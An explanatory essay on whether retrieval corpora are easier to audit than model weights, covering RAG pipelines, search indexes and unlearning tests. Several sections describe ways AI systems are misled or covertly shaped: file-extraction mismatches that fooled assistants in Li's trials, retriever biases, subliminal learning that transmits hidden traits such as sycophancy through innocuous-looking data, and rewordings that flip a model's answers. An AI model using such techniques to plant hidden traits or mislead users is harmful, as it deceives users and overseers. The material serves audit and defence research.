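# Is a retrieval corpus easier to audit than model weights?

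## What is being compared, and what an audit has to show

A language model is a program that continues text by repeatedly predicting a likely next token (a word or a fragment of one) and adding it to the passage. Its output depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers set during training. Parametric knowledge is the researchers' term for what a model can state or use from its weights alone. Many systems now also have a retrieval corpus, a collection of documents that the system searches when it receives a question so that it can add relevant passages to the model's input.

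An audit is a systematic check that ends in a stated claim about what is present, what is absent or what is likely to happen. This takes more than reading, and readable text helps a great deal with some such claims and hardly at all with others. That limits a natural inference many researchers make, that knowledge is easier to check in a corpus than in weights because people can read documents in a way they cannot read weights.

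### One question, answered from weights and from documents

*Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2026) uses the example question "When was Napoleon born?" A model without retrieval answers "August 15, 1769" because the date occurred often in its training text, and training raised the probability of those tokens after a question of this kind. *Reliable, Adaptable, and Attributable Language Models with Retrieval* (Asai, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) writes this as y = f_θ(x), where the output y depends only on the input x and the weights θ. The weights file has no entry for Napoleon that an auditor could open, and the weights that make the date likely also help to produce grammar and unrelated facts.

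In *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (2025), an antitrust opinion that had to explain the technology, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that models answering this way do worse on lesser-known information and can forget text from their training. Their training data also has a cutoff date, so a model whose data ended in October 2024 could not report Taylor Swift's 2025 engagement.

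Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds a search before the model answers. Shao, He and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, built a very large open system of this type, and their settings show the steps:

1. The operator cuts every document into chunks, here of 256 words.
2. A small auxiliary model (177 million parameters) turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for the text. Older systems count words instead.
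3. The operator stores the embeddings in a searchable index.
4. When a question arrives, the retriever computes an embedding for it, scores the chunks by similarity and returns the best k. Shao and colleagues set k to 3.
5. The system inserts the text of those chunks, the retrieved set, ahead of the question, with the best-scoring chunk nearest to it.
6. The model generates an answer from the question and the chunks together.

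Asai and colleagues write the last step as y = f_θ(x, z), where z is the retrieved text. In the Napoleon example, z might include an encyclopedia paragraph from which the model can copy the date. An auditor who doubts the answer can read z, which is at most 768 words at these settings.

But θ is still in the formula. If the three chunks don't contain the date, the model will probably give it anyway, since ordinary RAG systems typically fall back on internal knowledge, as Zhao and colleagues point out. For a fact this common, the output is the same either way, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the corpus supplied it. Auditing the corpus of a RAG system therefore still leaves the model's weights to be audited.

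### Who makes the claim, and how much they claim

In a position paper, Asai and colleagues argue that retrieval-augmented models should replace purely parametric ones, partly because retrieved text "can help practitioners inspect the correctness of model outputs manually". This claim covers only the few hundred words retrieved for one question, not the rest of the corpus. They also warn that simply putting passages in front of the question often leads models to make statements that the passages don't support.

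Zhao and colleagues go further. They object that in ordinary models the "entangled encoding makes it difficult to reliably inspect, verify, or update specific facts", and they try to keep the facts out of the weights in the first place. Their limited-memory language models learn from text in which an annotating model has marked facts as triples, such as (Napoleon, Birth Date) → August 15, 1769. Training normally penalises a model for every token it fails to predict. Here the penalty is

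L(θ) = −Σ m_t log p_θ(x_t | x_<t),

with m_t set to 0 wherever the token x_t belongs to a retrieved value, and to 1 almost everywhere else. The model gets no reward for memorising the date. It does get one for writing the lookup call that fetches the date from a database of 54.6 million triples. An auditor can then read both the call and the value that came back, and a question outside the database produces a lookup failure that the operator can detect. (Deleting an entry also removes the fact without retraining, on their tests.)

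This makes a much better case for inspectability than ordinary RAG does, but it has drawbacks. An earlier version of the work, *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2025), compared the design with a plain RAG baseline at 355 million parameters. The limited-memory model did better on open-ended biographies, where a trusted source supported 23.9% of its statements, compared with 20.1% for RAG, but it scored only 58.7% on filling in a missing fact, compared with RAG's 75.8%. Triples work well for facts such as birth dates but poorly for long explanations and unstructured material, which make up much of what people put in a corpus.

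In a successor, *Co-LMLM*, Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026) loosen the format by storing free-form spans of text, each tied to a source document. They describe the memory as "editable, human readable, auditable". It holds about 240 million entries built from Wikipedia, or about 2.2 billion with general web text added. The query is now a vector taken from the model's internal state instead of words, so an auditor can read the retrieved text but not the query that retrieved it. Feldman and colleagues say the memory benefits auditing only if the pathways to the knowledge stay legible, and this change makes the query half of the pathway harder to read.

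The designers of these systems mostly infer auditability from the architecture. Zhao and colleagues evaluate how well their models predict text, how factually accurate they are and how well they forget. Those evaluations don't measure how long a person would need to find one bad entry among 54.6 million.

### How much text there is

Until recently, a typical research corpus was Wikipedia, at under 5 billion tokens. Shao and colleagues assembled MassiveDS, which has 1.4 trillion tokens, about 83% of them from general web text. At roughly 1.3 tokens per English word, that is over four billion chunks. They found that performance on language modelling and several question-answering tasks kept improving as the corpus grew, with no obvious saturation. Adding documents also takes fairly little compute, because indexing needs only one pass through a small model, while training needs a forward and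 a backward pass through a model that is usually much larger. Operators therefore have good reasons to add documents, and each addition gives the auditor more to check.

The English part of mC4 shows how large an audited collection can be. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) counted 3,928,733,374 documents in it for *What's In My Big Data?*. A person who spent one minute on each document and worked 2,000 hours a year would need about 33,000 years to finish.

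Web search indexes are larger still, and they are retrieval corpora too. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia quotes an internal Google document that describes the company's Gemini model as treating Google Search "like a corpus" for RAG. Google puts the index at "hundreds of billions of webpages" and well over 100 million gigabytes on an undated page about its search engine. According to the transcript of *USA v Google* (2023), a lawyer at the antitrust trial suggested that the index held about 400 billion documents in 2020, and Google's witness answered "I don't know the specific number, but maybe". The court's opinion also states that Google removes duplicates from a trillion links and processes the remaining 100 billion for possible indexing. These figures refer to different stages and dates and do not match exactly, but the order of magnitude is clear enough.

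Outsiders can't inspect that index. Businesses can pay to connect a model to Google's results through Vertex AI, a cloud service, but the court found that they receive information from the ranked results and not the results themselves, so the corpus is about as closed to them as the weights of a commercial model.

Many retrieval corpora are small enough to read in full. A clinic with four hundred treatment protocols can have someone read them all, so its documents are plainly easier to check one by one than any model's weights. The comparison is harder when nobody can read the whole corpus.

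### Six tasks and three measures

"Is it easier to audit?" is too coarse a question to answer, because an auditor has several jobs to do and they differ in difficulty. In rough order of work they are:

1. Fix what is under audit. For a corpus this means the documents, the chunks and the version of the index, and for a model the exact weights.
2. Look up a known item. Someone names a document, a fact or a string, and the auditor establishes whether it is there.
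3. Find problems that nobody has named. In a corpus these might be false, private or poisoned documents, poisoned meaning that someone placed them there to change the system's answers. In weights the counterpart is hidden behaviour, a disposition that training put in and that the model does not admit when asked.
4. Predict which chunks the retriever will return, and for which questions. Weights have no exact equivalent, though predicting which inputs set off a behaviour comes close.
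5. Test combinations. A compositional hazard is a harmful result that a set of documents supports and no single document in it does. Four billion chunks make on the order of 10^28 possible sets of three.
6. Trace a bad answer to its cause, and repair it.

At each task "easier" can mean three things, and they need not agree.

The simplest thing to compare is what an audit requires: hours of skilled reading, machine time, and the access that the auditor has to obtain. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026) has an AI agent audit a Slovak web corpus under rules that distinguish counting from reading. The agent may run unlimited aggregate queries on counts, domains or crawl dates, but each document that it samples, searches out or opens uses one unit of a fixed inspection budget. That seems the right way to measure the work, since reading is the part that does not scale.

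Recall is the share of real problems that a check finds. It is hard to measure because, outside an experiment, nobody knows how many real problems there are. Researchers therefore plant a known number of problems and count how many the check finds, which estimates recall for problems that resemble the planted ones. Precision, the share of flags that turn out to be real problems, also matters, mainly because somebody has to read the false alarms.

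The third measure is the strength of the claim an auditor could honestly sign. Suppose an auditor draws 10,000 documents at random from the 3.9 billion in mC4 and finds nothing wrong in any of them. If a fraction p of the collection were bad, the chance of a clean sample would be (1 − p)^10,000, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 0.0003. The auditor can therefore sign, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 3 documents in 10,000 are bad, which still allows nearly 1.2 million bad documents in the collection. An exact search for a given string can cover every document, so it can support an unqualified claim that the string does not occur, but it leaves open whether the same fact occurs in other words.

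### What audits of training data can contribute

Most published audits of huge text collections examine training corpora, the text from which a model's weights were learned, rather than retrieval corpora. Much of the evidence on what it takes to check billions of documents therefore comes from training corpora, and applying it to retrieval corpora requires some care.

The techniques for auditing a training corpus carry over directly to a retrieval corpus, because they don't depend on what the text is for. Elazar and colleagues ran sixteen analyses on ten training corpora, totaling more than 35 terabytes, by counting and searching. The counting ran on one machine with 224 processors and 882 gigabytes of memory, and the searching ran on a separate cluster. Where exact counts would not fit in memory, they used compressed counts and accepted some error. They found that about half the documents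 in a corpus called RedPajama were duplicates, and that several corpora contained personal information and the test questions of standard benchmarks. Some of the text is also the same, since the retrieval corpus MassiveDS draws on three of the ten corpora: RedPajama, C4 and peS2o. The statistics of sampling and the price of reading a document are the same for both kinds of corpus.

What changes is the path from a document to an answer. In training, each document contributes small adjustments to the weights, mixed with those from every other document. In the usual form of RAG, a retrieved chunk reaches the model word for word. (There are rarer designs that feed encoded chunks into the model's inner layers or blend retrieved predictions into its output, and for those the statement needs qualifying.)

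This affects what an auditor should count. Zhao and colleagues cite findings that a model may learn a fact poorly if it occurs fewer than a few hundred times in training. Rare text can still do harm, because models can reproduce individual training passages verbatim, but percentages are at least a reasonable summary of a training corpus. They are a poor summary of a retrieval corpus, where one page can determine the answer to a question if it ranks among the top three, and a million bad pages may have no effect if no question retrieves them. Duplicates add repetition in training, but in retrieval three copies of one page can fill the whole retrieved set.

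A model's weights reflect its training corpus as it stood during training, so later changes to the corpus don't affect them. Retrieval corpora keep changing while the system is in use. Google says its crawlers run constantly to find new pages and revisit old ones, so any claim about what such an index contains needs a date.

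## Establishing exactly what text the model receives

Someone auditing a retrieval corpus will usually open its files in Word, a browser or a PDF viewer. The model instead receives text that several programs have produced from those files, and each program can change the content. An auditor who reads the files therefore learns what the model receives only if the programs changed nothing important.

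### From stored file to model input

The first program is an extractor, which opens a file and outputs plain text. An operator could instead have a vision model transcribe an image of each page, but most applications use extraction, which costs roughly a hundredth as much, according to Li (2026) in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*. An extractor can omit text that is visible on the page, include text that is not, or output the right text in the wrong order.

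Chunking then splits the text, which can separate a rule from its exception. Similarly, if a manual names a pump at the end of one chunk and gives its pressure limit at the start of the next, both chunks are accurate, but the model may receive the limit without the pump's name.

An embedding model accepts a limited number of tokens, and some software drops the excess without warning. The index then represents only the beginning of a long chunk, while the store keeps the full text. Text past the cut-off can still reach the language model, but only when the beginning of the chunk matches a question.

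The user's question may also change before the search. *Masking or Mitigating?* (Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) describes query rewriting, in which a language model rephrases the question, as standard in RAG systems. An auditor who enters the original question may therefore run a different search from the one the system ran.

Finally, the system assembles the prompt from its instructions, the retrieved set, any earlier conversation and the question. If the prompt is too long, a setting that the operator may never have looked at determines which part is cut. Two systems with the same corpus and the same retrieved set can therefore give their models different inputs.

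### What people see and what extractors output

Li measured the extraction step for Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. These formats spread text over many internal parts and store the display rules separately, so an extractor can make errors in many places.

The study covered ten widely used open-source extractors. Li first analysed source code to list the parts of a file that a library can read. Li then built test documents with a unique string in each place that can hold text, ran the extractors, and searched their output for the strings. Li compared the output with what Office displays in its default view. In 19 places, at least one extractor output text that a person would not see, such as speaker notes and hidden spreadsheet rows. In another 12, at least one extractor dropped text that a person would see, such as footers and footnotes. Extractors also altered visible text. Six of the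 seven spreadsheet extractors gave 1,000,000 for a cell that Excel displays as $1,000.

Ordinary files often contain these features. In a sample of 2,229 real documents, Li found speaker notes in 71% of presentations, footers in 56% of Word files, and number formats that materially change a displayed value in 7% of spreadsheets. An auditor who flagged every file with such a feature would flag most of the collection.

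One of Li's slides has three text boxes in a row, which a person reads as "Contractor indemnifies Client", meaning the contractor covers the client's losses. PowerPoint files record where each box sits but don't define a reading order, so every extractor needs its own rule. Some use the order in which the file lists the boxes, and others sort strictly by coordinates. On this slide, both rules swap only the two names, producing "Client indemnifies Contractor".

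Suppose this slide goes into a retrieval corpus. A reviewer opens it, finds the clause correct and approves it. The chunk contains the reversed clause, which has the same three words and so will probably still match a question about who covers the losses. The model answers that the client does, which is faithful to its input. A second reviewer who reads the chunks instead of the slides sees a fluent sentence and nothing odd. To find the error, someone has to compare the word order in the slide and the chunk, because the words are identical.

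Li made test documents for five mismatches of this kind and gave them to four chat assistants and four coding agents, ten times each, with ordinary requests such as "Summarize this file". A system counted as misled if its answer adopted the wrong reading without mentioning a discrepancy. This happened in 64% of the 400 trials and in 75% of those with chat assistants, and no system resisted all five mismatches. The spreadsheet value misled the systems most often, in 88% of its trials, and the reversed clause misled them in half.

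| System | Share of trials misled |
|---|---|
| Gemini | 100% |
| Copilot CLI | 86% |
| Codex | 82% |
| Claude (chat) | 80% |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | 80% |
| ChatGPT | 40% |
| Claude Code | 24% |
| Antigravity (Google) | 22% |

Products from the same company are at opposite ends of this table, which suggests that how a file reaches the model matters more than which model receives it. Li tested this directly in four of the five scenarios by giving three models only the extracted text. All three answered wrongly every time from an ordinary extractor's output and correctly every time from a clean control document.

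The 64% rate comes from five deliberately constructed scenarios, so it is weak evidence of how often ordinary documents mislead a system. Li also tested files that a user uploads, not documents already in an index, although the same extractors are commonly used for both. Switching to another format doesn't obviously help. Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, catalogued 25 kinds of mismatch in PDFs and tested seven commercial services, each of which was vulnerable to at least 12.

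Li's mitigation, Prism, reconstructs what a person would see in a document. The file-format standard determines most of this, including whether a row is hidden and how a number appears, so Prism applies the standard's rules directly, which takes about 0.5 milliseconds per document. Where the standard leaves the layout open, as it does for boxes on a slide, Prism renders the page with two separate engines, has a vision model read both images, and reports an ambiguity if the two readings differ. This slower process takes about 12 seconds. Prism recovered what a person would read in all five scenarios and in 28 further documents. On those 28, all 84 answers from three models were wrong when the models used ordinary extracted text, and none were wrong when they used Prism's text.

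At these speeds, the fast part could process a million documents in about eight minutes. A million presentations, nearly all of which need rendering, would take one machine about 139 days, processing them one at a time.

Prism can also check an existing extractor instead of replacing it, which is closer to an auditor's job. In that mode it flagged only 5 of 193 ordinary files. But it limits false alarms partly by accepting whole lines in a different order, so it wouldn't flag the reversed clause when each box forms its own line. The rule-based part doesn't yet handle the content of PowerPoint files, and in one test it let through text that was invisible to human readers.

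### The index is not text

Even with perfect extraction, the auditor has read only part of what determines the model's input. The input also depends on the index, which holds embeddings. These are lists of numbers, and nobody can tell by reading them which questions will retrieve a given chunk.

Reading the documents doesn't reveal which text the model will receive. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) built pairs of documents that contain the same answer but differ in one surface feature, with 250 queries for each comparison. For the query "When was Seyhun born?", one document gives the Iranian architect's name as "Seyhun" and the other as "Houshang Seyhoun". Both give his birth date as August 22, 1920. The retrievers tended to score the document with the query's exact spelling higher. They also favoured short documents, documents with the answer near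 the start, and documents that repeat a name.

In a harder test, Fayyaz and colleagues paired a document that combined these features but lacked the answer with one that contained the answer. For a question about who publishes the game *Assassin's Creed Unity*, one document repeats the title and mentions mixed reviews but doesn't name the publisher. The other names Ubisoft in the middle of a passage about a Nigerian town. Anyone reading both would pick the second. Across these pairs, even the best retrievers picked the document with the answer less than 10% of the time.

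The documents were artificial and the retrievers were fairly small, so the 10% shouldn't be taken as typical. Goyal and colleagues tested six retrievers of the same generation and found a significant bias in 21 of 24 combinations of retriever and feature. Rewriting the query with a language model reduced the number to 13, but this failed when several biases acted together. The retriever is a neural network with its own weights, so anyone auditing the corpus also has a second model to audit.

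### Text can have effects that its meaning does not explain

Reading a text is a way to audit it only to the extent that its effect on a model follows from its meaning. There is now good evidence that training data can affect a model in ways that do not follow from the data's meaning.

The evidence comes from subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues first demonstrated in 2025. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and then have it continue lists of numbers. They discard badly formatted lists and fine-tune a student model, usually a copy of the same base model, on about 10,000 of the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes answers "cat", although its training data contained only numbers. Cloud and colleagues found that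 language models could not identify the animal from the lists either, so replacing the human reader with an automated one does not solve the problem.

Hu and colleagues did manage to put the trait into words, by optimisation instead of reading. They searched for the instruction s that makes the numbers most probable. If s* is the teacher's real instruction, x a request and y the response, the expected loss is

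L(s) = constant + E_x[D_KL(p(y | x, s*) ‖ p(y | x, s))],

where D_KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It is zero when s predicts the same responses as s*, so in theory the real instruction fits the data best. In practice the search is approximate. With four animals and five runs each, the method recovered an instruction naming the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. One of them described an assistant with "a profound love for cats". The method was much less reliable when the researchers had biased the teacher by altering its internal activations instead of instructing it. It also needs gradients from a model, which means that auditing this text requires white-box access to weights.

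The data does not have to be generated by a model. Hu and colleagues also studied sets of 25,000 response pairs that an existing technique had selected from 740,000 pairs in a public dataset. Training on one such set made all five student models more sycophantic. The selected pairs look unrelated to sycophancy, and the effect depends on which pairs are in the set, so reviewing documents one at a time would not reveal it.

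It is less clear how often this matters outside experiments. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect appears only with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that saves resources by training a small add-on, and disappears when training updates all the weights. It also depended on context. In one setting, a student named wolves in 8.9% of answers before training and 50.4% after, but in only 12.9% once the researchers removed the system prompt it had trained with. However, *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports the effect in all eight new tasks it tried, and by changing how the student trains, Hu and colleagues produced it in models that had seemed resistant. The effect seems fragile, but LoRA is common enough that an auditor of fine-tuning data can't rule it out.

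None of this transfers directly to a retrieval corpus, because subliminal learning works through changes to the weights during training, and retrieval doesn't change the weights. Researchers have shown the effect by training models on text, not by having them retrieve it.

The wording of a retrieved passage may matter as well as its meaning. In *Model Hypnosis*, Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026) kept the weights fixed and reworded an irrelevant story placed before a moral question. Qwen3-8B answered "yes" 6% of the time with one version and 99.93% of the time with another that had the same meaning. They call this an "in-context analogue of subliminal learning". An automated search found these wordings, and random rewordings changed the answer far less. The question allowed only two answers, and the story was put directly into the prompt rather than retrieved. For a corpus, the risk therefore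 seems to come from passages deliberately worded to influence the model, but this remains untested.

### What a hash settles about weights

For weights, the question of what exactly is under audit has an easy answer. A cryptographic hash turns a file's bytes into a short fingerprint, and changing a single bit changes the fingerprint. If the deployed weights have the same hash as the audited ones, they are for all practical purposes the same weights, and the check takes minutes even for a very large file. (It does require access to the file. A customer who reaches a commercial model over the internet has only the model's name to go by.)

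An auditor can hash a corpus snapshot just as easily, but the hash covers only the stored files, not the extractor, chunking or prompt template. As Li points out, vendors can, without notice, change how those files are turned into the text the model receives.

The hash doesn't show what the weights do. Inspecting the weights is occasionally a better way to find out than reading the training data, as in subliminal learning. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, developed a "weight lens" that identified the hidden trait of nearly every student from the trained weights alone. A reader would have learned nothing about those traits from the numbers the students trained on.

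### What to hold before starting

An auditor who wants to make claims about the model's input, and not just about a folder of files, should have the following in hand:

1. The source files, with a hash for each and the date of the snapshot.
2. The extractor's name, version and settings, together with the text it produced and a sample of that text compared against the rendered pages.
3. The chunks as stored, each with a pointer to its place in the source file, so that a reviewer can see what the cut removed.
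4. The embedding model's weights and length limit, and a copy of the index built with them.
5. The search settings: any query-rewriting model and its instructions, any filters or re-ranking, and the number of chunks returned.
6. The prompt template, the order in which chunks go into it, and the rule for what to drop when the prompt is too long.
7. Hashes of the answering model's weights and of any add-ons such as LoRA adapters, plus the system prompt and sampling settings.
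8. A record of where any fine-tuning data came from, including which model generated or selected it.
9. Complete logged inputs for a sample of real questions, exactly as the model received them.

An auditor who is short of time should start with the logged inputs. They are the only item that shows the combined result of every step, and anyone can read them because they are ordinary text.

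## Checking whether a known item is present

A hospital may suspect that its retrieval corpus contains a letter naming a patient, or a publisher may ask whether a corpus contains a paragraph from one of its books. In both cases, the auditor knows what to look for. If the item is a whole file, the auditor can compare hashes, which will find only copies that are identical byte for byte. More often the item is a name, a phrase or a fact, and the auditor has to search the text. An ordinary text search is enough for a few hundred documents. Rereading billions of documents for each query would take far too long, so the operator builds an index once and searches that.

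### How exact search works

An inverted index works like the index at the back of a book. For each word, it lists the documents and positions where the word occurs. To find a phrase, a program compares the lists for the phrase's words and looks for positions that follow one another.

These lists can get very long. *Koala* (Vu, He and colleagues, 2023) reports that the phrase "plastic bags floating in the ocean" occurs twice in a large collection of Reddit posts, while "floating" occurs almost a million times and "the" 2.1 billion times. A well-written program starts from the rarest word, but even that word's list grows with the corpus, so a larger corpus takes more work to search.

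A suffix array avoids the lists. A suffix is the part of a text that runs from some position to the end. Take the text "banana", number its characters from 0, and add an end mark, #, that sorts before every letter. Then sort all the suffixes alphabetically:

| Row | Suffix | Starts at | Character before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | # | 6 | a |
| 1 | a# | 5 | n |
| 2 | ana# | 3 | n |
| 3 | anana# | 1 | b |
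| 4 | banana# | 0 | # |
| 5 | na# | 4 | a |
| 6 | nana# | 2 | a |

The "Starts at" column is the suffix array. Any string in the text is the beginning of some suffix, and sorting puts suffixes with the same beginning next to each other. To look up "ana", a program goes to the middle row, checks whether "ana" sorts before or after it, discards half the rows and repeats. The search ends at rows 2 and 3, so "ana" occurs twice, at positions 3 and 1. For a text of a trillion characters, about 40 halvings are enough. If no row begins with the string, that proves the string is not in the text, because every position in the text has a row.

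The drawback is size. Each row needs a number of about five bytes, so the array and the text together take up six times as much space as the text alone. The FM-index, which Ferragina and Manzini introduced in 2000, removes most of this. It keeps the last column of the table, here "annb#aa", and searches the query backwards. For "ana", the *find* operation goes as follows:

1. The last letter of the query is "a". Rows 1 to 3 begin with "a".
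2. The next letter back is "n". The characters before rows 1 to 3 are n, n and b, so "na" occurs twice. These are the first and second n in the last column. Equal characters keep the same order in the last column as in the sorted rows, so they lead to the first and second rows that begin with "n", rows 5 and 6.
3. The next letter back is "a". Both rows have an "a" before them, the second and third "a" in the last column. They lead to the second and third rows that begin with "a", rows 2 and 3. That makes two occurrences.

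This gives the count but not the positions. To find the positions, the *locate* operation uses a thinned-out suffix array that stores the starting position of, say, every third row (rows 0, 3 and 6). Row 3's stored position is 1. Row 2 has no stored position, so the program steps back one character, to the "n" that leads to row 6. Row 6's stored position is 2, so row 2 starts at position 3.

To save space, the index can discard the original text, because repeating the backward step reconstructs it. The index also stores the last column with short codes for frequent characters and keeps only a fraction of the positions. The tradeoff is slower searches, since each backward step may need a read from a different part of the disk.

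### Searching 83 terabytes

In 2023 the largest searchable training corpora were much smaller than today's. Piktus, Akiki and colleagues (2023), in *The ROOTS Search Tool*, built a suffix array over the 1.6-terabyte corpus of about 598 million documents used to train the language model BLOOM. Koala used compressed indexes for the public part of the training data of another model, OPT.

*Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) scaled the FM-index up to 83 terabytes of text, covering two training corpora, the Pile and DCLM-baseline, and seven web crawls from January to July 2025. The index takes up 37 terabytes, or 0.44 times the size of the text, while the search engine that Elazar and colleagues used needs about twice the size of the text. Storing an index of the whole Internet with earlier methods would cost around $500,000 a month, according to the University of Washington's Allen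 School (2026).

Building the index took 99 days on one machine with 128 virtual processors, and would take 19 hours on 137 such machines. Once the index is built, counting a ten-character string takes at most about 0.4 seconds in any of the corpora. Counting a 1,000-character passage takes between 5 and 25 seconds, depending on the corpus, and retrieving 3,000 characters of a matching document takes up to 4.5 seconds. An auditor could check 10,000 short names against one of these corpora in a little over an hour.

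Xu and colleagues used the index to look for benchmark contamination, meaning test questions that appear in training data. They took questions or reading passages from 24 benchmarks, cut each into overlapping strings of 50 characters, and labelled an item "dirty" if at least 80% of its strings occurred in a corpus. In DCLM-baseline, about 28% of the sampled questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, were dirty, as were 40.1% of the passages from SQuAD, a reading test. A language model then classified 82.6% of the dirty items in DCLM-baseline as appearing with the correct answer, in the same form as in the benchmark.

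Such a finding can quickly go out of date. For GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the share of dirty questions was 0.7% in one crawl, 74.2% in the next and 7.3% in the one after that.

The GSM8K matches also show why someone has to read what a search finds. Xu and colleagues traced them mainly to a dataset derived from GSM8K to test whether models notice errors in solutions. That dataset includes the GSM8K questions but replaces the correct answers with solutions containing deliberate errors.

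### What an empty search leaves open

An auditor usually wants to know whether a corpus contains a fact, but exact search finds only strings. *Infini-gram mini* is case-sensitive, so "NAPOLEON" and "Napoleon" are different queries. A search for "August 15, 1769" misses "15 August 1769", as well as every paraphrase and translation. Exact search can't find words in a scanned letter unless the extractor has transcribed the image. It also fails when a fact is spread over several documents. If one document says that the patient in room 12 has epilepsy and another says who was in room 12, no string connects the name with the illness. Combining searches is particularly hard with the FM-index, which can't efficiently check which documents contain two given strings because it would have to locate every match of both.

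A search can also suggest that an item is present when it is not. Piktus and colleagues found 231 references to the "death of Queen Elizabeth" in ROOTS, all of them about Elizabeth I, who died in 1603. An auditor who only counted matches could have concluded that a model trained on the corpus could have learned of Elizabeth II's death in 2022.

Listing variants helps when an item has only a few. A date has perhaps a dozen common formats, and an account number has fewer, but nobody can list all the ways of writing that a drug is safe during pregnancy.

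The usual remedy is semantic search, in which the auditor describes the fact and a retriever returns the most similar chunks. This can find paraphrases, and also translations if the embedding model handles several languages. But the search returns chunks even when none contains the fact, and their similarity declines gradually down the list, so an auditor who reads 50 results without finding the fact doesn't know whether it is in the 51st. Search programs for large collections also tend to save time by comparing the query with only part of the index, so they can miss even the closest chunk. An auditor can therefore use semantic search to confirm that a fact is present, by reading the chunk, but not to show that it is absent.

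*SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that represents each word as a vector and looks for sequences that match the query word by word, above a chosen similarity, with some allowance for added or missing words. For "olympics gold medal", it lists the words similar to "olympics" and drops any that don't occur in the corpus. It then extends the remaining words with words similar to "gold", drops any sequences that don't occur, and does the same for "medal". On a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, 95% of such searches finish within 0.28 seconds. The program found contaminated test questions that exact search had missed.

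The search is exhaustive, so an empty result proves that the corpus contains no sequence above the chosen similarity threshold. Yoneda and colleagues say it is often hard to find a threshold that is neither too tight nor too loose. "Gold medal" and "bronze medals" score about 0.62, although they describe different results, and a threshold strict enough to exclude this match will also exclude many real paraphrases. Their program avoids the choice by lowering the threshold until it has enough matches, which suits someone looking for examples but not someone trying to prove absence. The search can also miss a sentence that states the same fact in a different word order.

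An auditor can honestly sign a statement such as "none of these 40 strings occurs in the text extracted on 3 March". To certify that a *fact* is absent, the auditor would also have to argue that the 40 strings cover every way the corpus could express it. That argument is easy to make for a passport number but mostly guesswork for a medical claim.

### Why a wrong answer doesn't show that a model lacks a fact

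Weights contain no text to index, so the auditor has to prompt the model. If the model outputs an obscure fact that it was very unlikely to produce by chance, the fact is in the weights. If it doesn't, the auditor has learned only that those prompts failed to elicit the fact. The auditor can't try every possible prompt, and there is no equivalent of a sorted list of suffixes to show that the search is complete.

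Searching the training corpus doesn't establish whether an item is in the weights either. Piktus and colleagues found at least seven sources in ROOTS for a quotation from *Macbeth* that BLOOM failed to complete. (It did complete the best-known speech from *Hamlet*, for which they found at least 47.) BLOOM had the chance to learn the *Macbeth* quotation, but whether some trace of it remains in the weights is still unknown.

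Research on unlearning provides the best evidence on how far to trust a test that fails to find an item in a model. In unlearning, developers change a trained model's weights to remove chosen knowledge. Researchers know the knowledge was there beforehand, so they can see when a test wrongly indicates that it is gone.

Sometimes the scoring wrongly indicates that unlearning has succeeded, because it tracks the wording of an answer rather than the fact. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) gives the example of a model asked which language the writer Hsiao Yun-Hwa usually writes in. After unlearning, the model replied "She mainly writes in English", which is the fact it was supposed to have lost, even though the probability of the original answer had fallen from 0.98 to 0.06 and a measure of word overlap from 1.00 to 0.20.

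In other cases the questions are too narrow. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) compared direct and indirect questions about the same knowledge. Two unlearning methods, RMU and ECO, looked effective on the direct questions, but the models still leaked substantially on the indirect ones. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that unlearning a fact in one language doesn't necessarily remove it in others. It also reports that quantizing a model, which means rounding its weights to save memory, can bring back knowledge that seemed to be gone, so an audit of the full-precision model may not hold for a quantized copy.

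Access to a model's internals helps, but it doesn't settle the question. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) estimated how much a model's internal representations still reveal about whether a text belonged to the removed set. Because the answer is yes or no, complete information would be one bit. Gradient-based unlearning methods left 0.41 bits in a Llama model even where the standard metric suggested success. RMU left 0.08 bits, the lowest of the methods compared, although another study found that it leaked under indirect questions. The two studies measured different things, so they don't contradict each other, but an auditor who had run only the internal test would probably have trusted RMU too much.

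Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the exact failure rates may differ in larger ones. In a model of any size, though, the next question could still elicit the item even if every earlier one failed.

### Establishing absence through the training data

If asking the model can't prove absence, a developer can try to keep the knowledge out of its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of general web text, then on 50 billion tokens in a final phase with more instructional and specialised material. The knowledge they wanted to keep out was biology that serves as a harmless stand-in for information relevant to biological weapons.

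The filter first searched every training document for key terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on the unwanted subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the main corpus, stayed in without further checks. A small classifier then judged whether the rest were really about the subject. Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 H100 processors, and the classifier used an estimated 0.83% of the computation needed for training.

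The strictest filter used no classifier and removed every document that the term search had flagged, which was 8.42% of the main corpus. A weaker version used the classifier to keep some flagged documents, but only in the final phase. The strictest filter is better for someone who wants to claim that an item is absent, because a classifier that keeps harmless documents may also let harmful ones through.

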